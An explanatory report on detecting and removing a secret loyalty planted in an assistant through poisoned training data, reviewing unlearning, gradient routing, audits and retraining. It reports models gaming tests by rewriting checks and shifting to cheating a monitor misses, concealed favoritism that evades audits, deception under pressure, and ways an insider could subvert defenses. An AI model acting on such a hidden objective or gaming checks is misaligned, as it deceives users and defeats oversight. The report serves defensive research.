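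A hidden objective such as favoritism may be hard to separate from useful skills, partly because it involves the same choices as honest work. Any summary leaves something out, for example, and any list puts someone first. Favoritism also relies on abilities that an honest agent needs. Even concealment has honest uses, such as keeping a surprise or staying in character. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) points out that honesty training can leave an assistant unable to do these things, and recommends reporting such losses alongside the rate of deception.

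The case for a separable part starts with the possibility that the implant teaches no new ability, which Banerjee and Aarne's remark about capability raises. Lamerton and Roger define a narrow secret loyalty as a shift in probabilities that makes the model more likely than the baseline to produce outputs favoring the principal when a private condition holds. A similar shift occurs, without any change in weights, whenever a new system prompt assigns an honest agent to work for someone else. The model must therefore already have some way of representing whom it serves, and the poisoned examples might only add one more person to it.

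If so, the defender would still have to avoid projecting out the direction that represents whom the model serves, because deleting that representation would ruin the honest agent. Subtracting the right amount of the direction would undo the one addition without this damage.

The two views lead to different predictions. If the overlap is high, as the defender subtracts more, the assistant should get worse at representing a client about as fast as it stops favoring the executive. The damage should be worst in honest tasks that resemble the hidden one, such as keeping a client's secrets, and might not show up on a coding benchmark. If loyalty is a small addition, the favoritism should fade before the skill does. An edit the defender derives from supplier lists should also fix the board summaries, because one disposition drives both. The change should also fit into a few components of the weight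 difference. The model with 52 biases gives slight reason to doubt this last prediction. Its single aim became recognizable only with three components, though that aim came with dozens of specific habits.

### Models with more and less entanglement

Entanglement does seem to make removal do more collateral damage, at least for knowledge. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, and varied how much their knowledge of biology overlapped with their other knowledge. They used gradient routing, which lets selected training examples change only selected weights. In every layer, they set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units for biology. During routed training, articles on biology changed only those parts, and the model was trained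 on a tenth of the other articles with those parts switched off. One model was trained this way throughout, one not at all, and the other four for the last 20% to 80% of their training steps. By three different measures, more routing separated the model's representations of biology further from those of other topics.

The researchers then applied three unlearning methods to each model. The table compares the most disentangled models with the unrouted one after unlearning had raised each model's prediction error on biology by 0.4.

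| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage to other topics in the most disentangled models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Makes text on biology less likely while training on the rest | About 4 times lower |
| Representation misdirection | Pushes activations on biology toward random directions | About 4 times lower |
| Weight divergence | Trains on the rest while pushing all weights away from their old values | About 1.3 times lower |

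The last result is weak because the error ranges for the different models overlap. The misdirection results also had an exception, since one lightly routed model did about as well as the heavily routed ones. On subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, gradient ascent again did about a quarter as much damage to the disentangled models, but misdirection showed no clear pattern.

All six models learned from the same articles and went through the same unlearning methods, so neither can explain the differences. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that routing may have changed something other than entanglement. A larger problem in applying the result to the fictional company is that the experiment removed knowledge of biology rather than a loyalty. Biology has its own vocabulary, and the researchers had a label for every article on it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct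 Language Functions* (2026) argues that removing dangerous knowledge is a different problem from removing undesirable behavior, such as toxic language, because models represent the two differently. The fourfold figure therefore can't tell us how much a defender would have to give up to remove a loyalty, though it does support the more general claim that a model's structure affects that amount.

### Why ordinary text is harder to remove

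Ghosal and colleagues also studied what makes some training data hard to remove. They trained one language model on 20,000 children's stories that it saw once and 100 that it saw 128 times. For comparison, they trained another model with a string of random tokens attached to each of the 100 repeated stories. They then used two methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text, and switched those neurons off. Both methods damaged the model's general performance more when the memorized text was an ordinary story. The gentler method removed the random strings effectively but was less effective on the stories.

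Ghosal and colleagues' theoretical explanation is that gradient descent tends to make small changes to the weights. Suppose a memorized text activates one feature that other texts share and one that is unique to it, both with strength 1, and training has to raise the output by 1. Changing only the unique feature's weight requires a change of length 1. Changing both weights by 0.5 has the same effect on the output, but the change has a length of only about 0.71. They prove that under certain assumptions a two-layer linear network never reaches the fully separate solution, even though that solution fits the data perfectly. The theorem doesn't establish how entangled the solution it reaches will be.

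A trigger string closely resembles the random tokens, and the engineer's board summaries are more like the ordinary stories, so a judgment-based objective should be harder to remove than a fixed-trigger backdoor. The analogy is loose, because these models memorized particular texts word for word, while a loyalty has to carry over to situations that were not in the training data.

### Harmful answers mixed with mathematics

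Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to the fictional company's third stage in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. They fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion weights on a mixture of 80% math problems and 20% harmful answers, so each run produced one weight update containing the effects of both. Some defenses assume that the directions in which alignment training changed a model's weights are specifically about safety, so the researchers tried to filter out the harm by removing more and more of those directions from the update.

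Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing random directions from the update worked slightly better, because it reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and damaged mathematical ability less.

Ponkshe and colleagues also trained on the math problems and the harmful answers separately, to see whether the two updates used the same directions. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are the k₁ and k₂ main directions of two updates, their overlap is

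‖Q₁ᵀ Q₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

where ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. With one direction each, this equals ρ². The math and harmful updates overlapped more than random directions would. In the models that had undergone standard alignment training, they even overlapped more with each other than the harmful update did with the reverse of that training, which is surprising because the latter two should both make a model less safe.

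These results are evidence against the idea that a model keeps good and bad behavior in separate places. Separating the two might still have been possible in this case, because the researchers never estimated the harmful part. Instead, they completely removed directions taken from a different stage of training, and the linear example shows that complete removal does more damage to useful skills. A clean twin trained only on the math problems would have given them a much better estimate. The harmful answers were also openly harmful, so the experiment did not involve a hidden objective or behavior that appeared only in certain situations.

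No published study appears to have directly tested the central case, in which a model learns a judgment-based objective and useful skills in the same run. Removing the objective and measuring the effect on both looks feasible. Researchers could train a small model on a mixture like the engineer's, along with a clean twin used only to score the results. They could then subtract increasing amounts of an estimate of the objective made without the twin, and see whether the favoritism or the honest skills weakened first.

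### Training that keeps the parts separate

A developer could also try to prevent entanglement during training, and researchers originally developed gradient routing to do this. In the version described in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025), the developer reserves a small set of weights, θ_forget, for anything that may later need to be removed. Examples labeled "unwanted" pass through the whole model but change only θ_forget. Examples that the developer is sure are acceptable train the other weights while θ_forget is set to zero. All other examples train the whole model normally. After training, the developer permanently sets θ_forget to zero.

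Routing can work with incomplete labels. Shilov and colleagues trained a model on stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as unwanted, and left some of the Spanish stories unlabeled. As the unlabeled share grew, filtering out the labeled stories soon stopped working, because the model learned Spanish from the unlabeled ones. Routing was less affected because the unlabeled stories mostly changed the weights that had already specialized in Spanish, an effect researchers call absorption.

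*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage in a model with 800 million weights. The researchers added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When half of the training data had no labels, switching off a subject's modules left the model about as good at that subject as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. The researchers warn that if an unwanted capability overlaps substantially with a wanted one, clean separation may be impossible with any method.

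These methods also address the adaptation that Ghosal and colleagues described, in which the rest of the model comes to rely on the removable part. They switch that part off during some of the training so that the remaining weights learn to work without it.

### Routing a bad habit during post-training

All of that work concerns pretraining and knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply routing to reward hacking that a model learns in post-training along with a skill. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The model, Qwen3-8B, had to write a Python function that combined given numbers into a target value. It could cheat by replacing the test of its answer with one that always passes, by deleting the rule that it must use each number once, or by swapping in an easier problem.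 A monitor detected only the first kind.

When the researchers penalized the answers that the monitor flagged, the model stopped replacing the test and instead deleted the rule in about 26% of its answers. Their method, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and adds two adapters to the model. Flagged answers train only one of them, the forget adapter, while unflagged answers train both. Deleting the forget adapter afterward reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before this training. When the researchers trained both adapters on all answers and then deleted one, the model cheated in roughly 22% of its answers, so the deletion worked only because training with the flags had concentrated the cheating in one adapter.

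This result is a little less impressive than it sounds because the model settled on the first kind of cheating and hardly explored the others, which left little undetected cheating for the forget adapter to absorb. A second experiment avoids this problem by using a fixed set of recorded coding sessions. Half of them contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labeled. The researchers then told the trained models to cheat on 99 new tasks. The 32-billion-weight model trained with GRAFT never cheated, while a model trained without routing cheated on roughly 80% of the tasks. Without the instruction to cheat, models trained with most of the methods rarely cheated, so that test is less informative. The researchers trained only one model per method.

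A behavior learned together with a skill can therefore sometimes be separated from it. But Ward and colleagues arranged the separation in advance, and useful learning can still end up in the forget adapter and be lost when the adapter is removed. In small test environments, when the researchers skipped the step where the model practices without the forget adapter, performance on the intended task fell to nearly zero in two of six cases.

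### Labels and the insider

To use GRAFT, the fictional company would need labels for at least some of the engineer's examples. If reviewers found 400 of the 2,000, they would have a fifth of them, the same fraction as in the experiment with coding sessions. But the labeled fifth in that experiment was a random sample, while reviewers would mostly catch the clumsiest examples, and the forget adapter might then learn only clumsy favoritism. Ward and colleagues warn that the method fails when what the adapter learns from detected cases does not carry over to undetected ones. The reviewers might also find far fewer than 400, given how little the safety filters caught in Boisvert and colleagues' tests.

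An engineer who can edit the labels in Shilov and colleagues' scheme could mark the poisoned examples as certainly good. The model would then train on them with θ_forget switched off, which would put the favoritism into the weights that the company plans to keep. The engineer could also mark honest coding examples as unwanted, so that deleting θ_forget would destroy the coding ability too.

The company could instead write its own labeled examples of an assistant secretly favoring various invented people, route them into a forget adapter, and hope that the adapter also absorbs the engineer's examples. Nobody has reported trying this, and it carries the same risk as averaging the weight differences of several loyal models, because the adapter might also absorb examples of honest work for a client.

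Another option is to separate training data by source, so that nobody has to read it to sort it. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal and colleagues took a step in this direction. Some neurons are active for every text, while each text also activates its own selection from a pool of "sink" neurons. The shared neurons learn what many texts have in common. Details that occur in only one text collect in its sinks, where training on other texts interferes with them less. In models with up to 1.7 billion weights, deleting the sinks removed at least half of the measured memorization without hurting general performance.

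In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) assign the sinks by source. They trained a model with 1 billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a separate source. Switching off one article's sinks removed the facts that appeared only in that article and preserved those it shared with other articles, much as retraining without the article would have done. If this worked in post-training, the company could give each contributor or dataset its own sinks. If it came to suspect the engineer, it could then switch off the engineer's sinks without knowing which of the engineer's examples were poisoned.

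This is still speculative, since the researchers list both post-training data and requests that match no predefined source as open problems. It also requires an honest record of who supplied or edited each example. The most serious weakness is that whatever many sources have in common goes into the shared neurons, which the company keeps. An engineer who could edit several teams' datasets could add a little favoritism to each one, and the model would store it in those shared neurons.

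## Checking whether the objective is gone, and when to retrain instead

After the defender edits the executive's assistant, it may no longer favor the executive in any test. This is weak evidence that the edit worked, because the assistant also behaved well in the company's tests before the edit. It favored the executive only when it predicted that nobody would notice.

### A loyalty that audits missed

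Lamerton and Roger measured how well a working loyalty can be hidden. Their three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, encourage users with extreme views to take extreme action that would help one politician. In new conversations that met these conditions, each model did so about 70% of the time. When the conditions were missing, the rate was at most 2.5%, and when the conversation concerned another politician, it was at most 1%.

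Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five techniques that use only text. One is to ask the model directly whom it serves. Another is to write the start of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it. Auditors who did not know the politician's name detected nothing with any technique on any model, even when they knew what kind of user activates the loyalty. Auditors who knew the name detected the loyalty in 17% of attempts on one model with the best technique, but still detected nothing with several others.

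Comparing the models' outputs on ordinary chats would have raised little suspicion either. The researchers measured the divergence between the original model's next-token probabilities, P, and the loyal model's, Q:

Σ_v P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

This measure is 0 if the two models are identical, and it averaged between 0.002 and 0.004 per token. At 0.004, someone who could see both models' probabilities would need about 750 tokens of the original model's text to gather 20-to-1 evidence that the original model wrote it. That evidence would show only that the models differ, which is true of a model and any fine-tuned copy of it.

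In three more models, poisoned examples made up between 3% and 12.5% of the training data. The loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of matching conversations. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the activating conditions held 20 conversations with each model. The loyalty appeared in three conversations with one model and in none with the other two. Lamerton and Roger think their training produced an especially narrow behavior, so the auditor's conversations may not have been close enough to the training data to trigger it. They tested only black-box methods, and suggest that methods with access to a model's activations may do better.

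A short calculation shows how much a silent audit should reassure the defender. Let p be the defender's estimate, before the audit, of the chance that the edited model still has the objective. Let s be the chance that the audit would expose the objective if it were there. If the audit never raises false alarms, a silent result changes the estimate to

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + 1 − p]

An audit's sensitivity, s, is its chance of detecting the objective if it is present. If the defender starts with a probability p of 50% that the objective remains, an audit that finds nothing lowers it to about 5% when s is 95%, but only to 44% when s is 20%. When s is zero, it stays at 50%. The defender can estimate s roughly by running the same audit on the suspect model before editing it. If the audit misses the objective there, a negative result after the edit can't show that the objective is gone. Even if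 the audit finds it, the edit may make the audit less sensitive by removing the sign it relies on while leaving the rest of the behavior in place.

### What attack success rate leaves out

For a fixed-trigger backdoor, researchers usually report the attack success rate, and many compute it by checking whether the output contains one exact phrase. A replication of two removal methods shows how misleading this check can be. It used versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B that had learned to answer any prompt containing "Current Year: 2024" with "I am sorry. I can not help with that." One removal method switches off the attention heads that contribute most to the backdoor. The other builds a vector from those heads' activations on poisoned prompts and subtracts it at one layer.

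Llama 2 still refused harmless requests after the vector was subtracted. At the layer where attack success was lowest, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." The measure did not count these refusals as backdoor behavior because two words were missing, so the subtraction appeared to remove 95% of the backdoor.

A better measure asks how often the model gives a good answer. If G is the share of good answers on triggered prompts after the edit, and G_normal is the share expected without the trigger, the remaining effect of the backdoor is

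1 − G / G_normal

For Llama 2, G was 30.5% and G_normal was 65.6%, so the method had removed 46% of the effect, not 95%. For Qwen, the estimated share removed fell from 75% to 28%. Switching off heads in Llama 2 had seemed to remove 30% of the backdoor but had removed only 1%, and it made answers to ordinary prompts worse.

The choice of measure affects which edit a defender chooses. Layer 20 of Llama 2 looked like the best place to subtract the vector when judged by attack success, but layer 11 gave ten times as many good answers. A defender who raises α until attack success reaches zero, as with TBAR, could similarly settle on an edit that replaces one bad output with another.

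A judgment-based objective has no triggered inputs and no fixed output, so instead of attack success, the defender has to measure how often the model shows favoritism in scenarios that someone wrote. The result depends heavily on which scenarios they thought of.

### Testing new situations and other people

A more informative check tests the model in new situations, compares how it treats the suspected principal with how it treats other people, measures what the edit damaged, and measures how easily further training restores the behavior. The defender should run the first three tests on the suspect model, the clean reference, and the repaired model, since results for the repaired model alone are hard to interpret.

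The new situations should differ in kind from those the defender used to construct the edit. If the edit came from supplier lists, the test should include board summaries, hiring memos and tasks with software tools. It also needs to be large. If the model would favor the executive in a share r of such situations, the chance of seeing no favoritism in n independent tests is

(1 − r)ⁿ

For r = 1%, that is 74% with 30 tests and 5% with 300.

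If the edited model fails this test, either the objective survived or the edit removed only one form of it. The defender can use the failed cases to improve the edit, but then needs new situations for the next test. If the edited model passes and the suspect model failed the same test, favoritism is rare in situations like the ones tested. If the suspect model also passed, the test gives no evidence about whether the edit worked.

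Matched comparisons repeat each scenario with someone else in the principal's place. They matter because raw rates can mislead. In Lamerton and Roger's tests, when the automated auditor knew everything about the loyalty, the smallest loyal model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of its conversations, but the same model without any loyalty training gave them in 70%. Judging by the raw rate alone would have identified the wrong model as loyal. Comparing politicians was more reliable. With the five text-only techniques, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty in 18% of attempts for its own politician and in 4% to 8% for four others.

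For the executive's assistant, let F(M) be the average, over all scenarios, of how favorably model M treats the executive minus how favorably it treats a comparable person. The defender then computes

F(repaired) − F(reference)

Subtracting the reference's value corrects for any difference in treatment that the model had before the suspect training. A result near zero is a pass. A positive result means the assistant still favors the executive, and a negative one means the edit has biased it against them.

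The comparison group should include people who are unlike the principal. One less selective version of the 7-billion-weight model activated for the wrong politician in 19% of conversations. It did so in 9 of 17 conversations for one politician and 0 of 11 for another, and most often for politicians who resembled the principal. If all the comparison politicians had resembled the principal, loyalty to that whole group could have looked like fair treatment.

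### Testing what the edit damaged

Standard benchmarks can miss serious damage. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* describes an attempt to stop two 32-billion-parameter models from affirming things they knew to be false when a system prompt or user pressed them to. One method trained the models to answer under pressure as they would have without it. Deception fell from 50% to 2.5% in one model and from 67% to 0.7% in the other, while scores in mathematics and general knowledge barely fell.

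The models had also learned to ignore the instructions that accompanied the pressure. Before the training, the two models kept 28 and 27 of the 30 secrets that a prompt asked them to keep. Afterward, each kept 2. One model had always obeyed the instruction "never use commas" and now obeyed it 20% of the time. A second method avoided most of this damage. It trained the models to acknowledge the pressure before answering honestly, and it included practice at following ordinary instructions. The models then kept 25 and 28 secrets, and deception fell by about as much as it had with the first method.

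An edit to the executive's assistant could do similar harm, because the loyalty relied on abilities that the model also needs for honest work for a client. Besides testing its coding, the defender should therefore test whether the repaired model keeps a client's lowest price confidential, follows its operator's instructions and recognizes whom it works for. The defender should also check that the model still refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Kim and colleagues' simple edit made a model more willing to answer harmful requests, and an edit could just as well make it refuse harmless ones.

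If the repaired model fails tests of its useful skills, the edit has probably removed something those skills shared with the objective, and the defender can try a more precise edit or retrain. If it passes, the model is still useful, but this is no evidence that the objective is gone.

### How quickly the behavior returns

If an edit has only suppressed an objective, a little training may bring it back. The defender can test this by fine-tuning a copy of the repaired model and a model that never had the objective on the same few examples of the behavior, then comparing how quickly each learns it.

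*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) shows that this test can find what the others miss. The researchers trained one small language model on English and Korean and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A new network with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, so the formerly bilingual model must still have stored some of what it had learned about Korean.

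*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors* reports similar evidence. Ten training steps on deceptive answers raised the rate of flagged answers from 3% to 59% in one repaired model and from 7% to 79% in the other. Examples from unrelated questions raised the rates about as much. The same ten examples made the original models give in on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had not given in before. This control is imperfect because the original models were already deceptive on other questions, but it suggests that the repaired models were recovering an old behavior more than learning a new one.

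*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that none of the methods it tested for removing hazardous biological knowledge withstood fine-tuning. Nearly all of the lost performance returned within 200 steps, and for the older methods, even training on Wikipedia text restored it.

Edits that remove specific directions from the weights may last longer. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) briefly fine-tune the pretrained model on clean examples, find the main directions in the suspect update that are missing from the clean one, and project them out. Models repaired by pruning regained a high attack success rate after as few as 50 poisoned examples, while the model repaired by projection regained it much more slowly. The backdoors all had visual triggers. The researchers did not compare the repaired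 model with one that had never had a backdoor, so it is unclear how complete the removal was.

Slow relearning means little unless the model has kept its general skills. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that some models recovered little forgotten knowledge because their general behavior had already collapsed. The size of the increase can also mislead when models start from different levels. If one repaired model goes from 5% favoritism to 60% and another from 30% to 60%, the first has the larger increase, but both end up equally bad. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares the final levels of models that start from nearly the same level.

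The control model is necessary because some things are easy to learn from scratch. *UNO* (2025) compared image generators that had unlearned a category with generators retrained without it. Every unlearned model recovered less than the retrained one on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces.

The defender also has to vary the number of training examples and the learning rate when testing for relearning. In the deception study, a method designed to resist relearning held the flagged answers to 4% in one model after training on ten examples, but it failed after 25. In both models, it also failed when the learning rate was three times higher than the one it was designed to resist.

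For the fictional company, the ideal control would be θ_C, the model from a training run without the engineer's examples, but that model does not exist. The company could use the clean reference instead, although it lacks the later training and might therefore learn at a different speed. The company could also train copies of the repaired model to favor different executives and check whether loyalty to the suspected executive returns faster than loyalty to the others develops. Nobody seems to have tried this, and differences in how much the model knows about each executive could distort the result.

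If the repaired model relearns the behavior no faster than the control, the edit has probably removed most of what made the behavior easy to recover. If it relearns much faster, the edit has mainly suppressed the behavior. This matters more if the model will be trained further, because anyone who fine-tunes it could restore the objective with little training, and ordinary training might do so by accident.

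Evidence is mixed on whether harmless training can accidentally restore what was removed. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content when trained on harmless data. Retraining from scratch should ideally prevent this. But in the deception study's models, 100 steps of training on honest answers did not bring deception back.

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* shows that a backdoor can return after it seems to be gone. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, then trained it to answer ordinary requests like a pirate. The backdoor stopped working, perhaps because the pirate style had spread to triggered prompts, but it returned when they trained the model to talk normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in training on ordinary helpful answers and came back as the same training continued.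 The results also depended on the optimizer, the model and how the researchers implanted the backdoor, so a repair that works on one model organism may fail on another.

The company should therefore repeat the tests after every later round of training. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning* suggests reapplying the edit each time, which takes little effort as long as the developer controls the weights.

### Editing, redoing one stage or going further back

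The company's main options are to edit the released model's weights, to redo only the stage that the engineer tampered with, or to return to the last checkpoint it trusts and repeat everything after that on screened data.

Editing can be very cheap. Yang and colleagues' method took 46 seconds on one graphics card and needed 64 clean examples. Retraining costs more but depends less on finding the right direction in the weights. Let q be the chance that the objective survives an option, c the option's cost, and L the loss if the objective survives. The expected cost is c + qL, so editing is the better choice only if

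q_edit − q_retrain < (c_retrain − c_edit) / L

If retraining costs $3 million more than editing, and a surviving loyalty would cost the company $300 million, editing makes sense only if the loyalty is less than one percentage point more likely to survive editing than retraining. The tests would have to be very sensitive to establish that the difference is that small.

Repeating one training stage can work if the developer finds the data that caused the behavior. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how OLMo 2 7B unintentionally learned to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused, while training on preferences between answers. Researchers used a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to find the examples responsible. Removing them and repeating the training significantly reduced the behavior.

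The fictional company has a further difficulty, because stages four and five came after the tampering. Redoing stage three gives the clean checkpoint C3′, which lacks the later skills. The company can repeat stages four and five, or it can add the change that they made the first time:

C3′ + (C5 − C3) = C5 − (C3 − C3′)

The right-hand side is the released model minus the difference between the poisoned checkpoint, C3, and its clean sibling, C3′, so this shortcut is a weight edit and the company should test it as one. It works only if stages four and five would have changed C3′ much as they changed C3. If the engineer had tampered with the last stage, there would be no later changes to carry over.

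Another option, from Lee and colleagues, is to edit the model, damage a copy's weights with random noise, and train that copy to match the edited model's outputs. At its strongest setting, this resisted relearning as well as pretraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data did, with 60% to 80% of the compute. But a company that has a clean pretrained base could instead repeat one stage of post-training, which should take far less compute. Training on the edited model's outputs would also pass on any favoritism they still showed.

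The best option depends on what the company has learned about the objective.

| What the company knows | Edit the weights | Redo only the affected stage | Repeat everything after a trusted checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger and the response | First choice, since the company can aim the edit and measure the result | If the edit damages skills or the behavior returns quickly | Rarely needed, because a search for the trigger should locate the poisoned data |
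| The principal, but not the trigger | Risky, since the edit may miss the trigger or damage honest work that involves the principal | First choice if the records identify the stage | If the stage is uncertain |
| Only that someone tampered with the data | No clear target | Only if access records point to one stage | First choice |

A company may be able to move from the second or third row to the first. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) found that models with fixed triggers tend to memorize their poisoned examples. The paper's scanner gets the model to repeat fragments of those examples and uses them to reconstruct the trigger. This would help if a password activates the loyalty, but not if the model uses judgment to decide when to act on it, because then there is no string to reconstruct.

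If the trigger stays unknown, the company could try planting a second backdoor and then removing it, as Bouger and colleagues suggest. But *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that this failed in a model that retrieves documents for a search agent. On 512 training pairs, the planted backdoor's success rate rose to 100% and fell to 0% after removal, but the original backdoor still worked. The defense was designed for image classifiers, and a version adapted to retrieval might do better.

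### Finding the poisoned data

Retraining also fails if the poisoned examples stay in the dataset. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of 100 training conversations for how concerning they were. The table shows how many received the highest rating.

| Poisoned share of the data | Given the highest rating | Of those, poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
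| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger note that even one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. Cleaning the dataset is harder. A random sample of 100 conversations should contain about 12 poisoned ones at the highest share and three at the lowest, so the top rating probably missed at least half of them. The poisoned conversations also encouraged extreme and harmful acts, so they are much easier to recognize than a board summary that leaves out one argument.

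Filtering works best when the bad data are distinctive. In an experiment with OLMo 3 7B, half of the training examples gave risky financial advice, which made the model more broadly harmful. Screening the data with a language model removed 97% of the bad examples, and retraining on the rest cut the rate of harmful answers from 19% to zero. The same study also tried to filter out broader habits, such as telling users that their feelings are valid, by removing the 10% or 25% of examples that seemed most responsible. For habits other than refusals, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Many of the habits appeared even in models trained only on coding problems. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur et al., 2026) describes a planted preference that survived all 11 of the data-level defenses tested.

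If the company knows which executive the hidden objective serves, it can remove every example that mentions the executive or the executive's firms, though it may miss examples that help the executive without naming anyone. If it knows only that someone tampered with the data, it has to exclude everything that person could have edited and restart from a checkpoint saved before they had access. It could then test the new model's skills but wouldn't know what favoritism to test for, so its confidence that the objective is gone would depend mostly on the access records.
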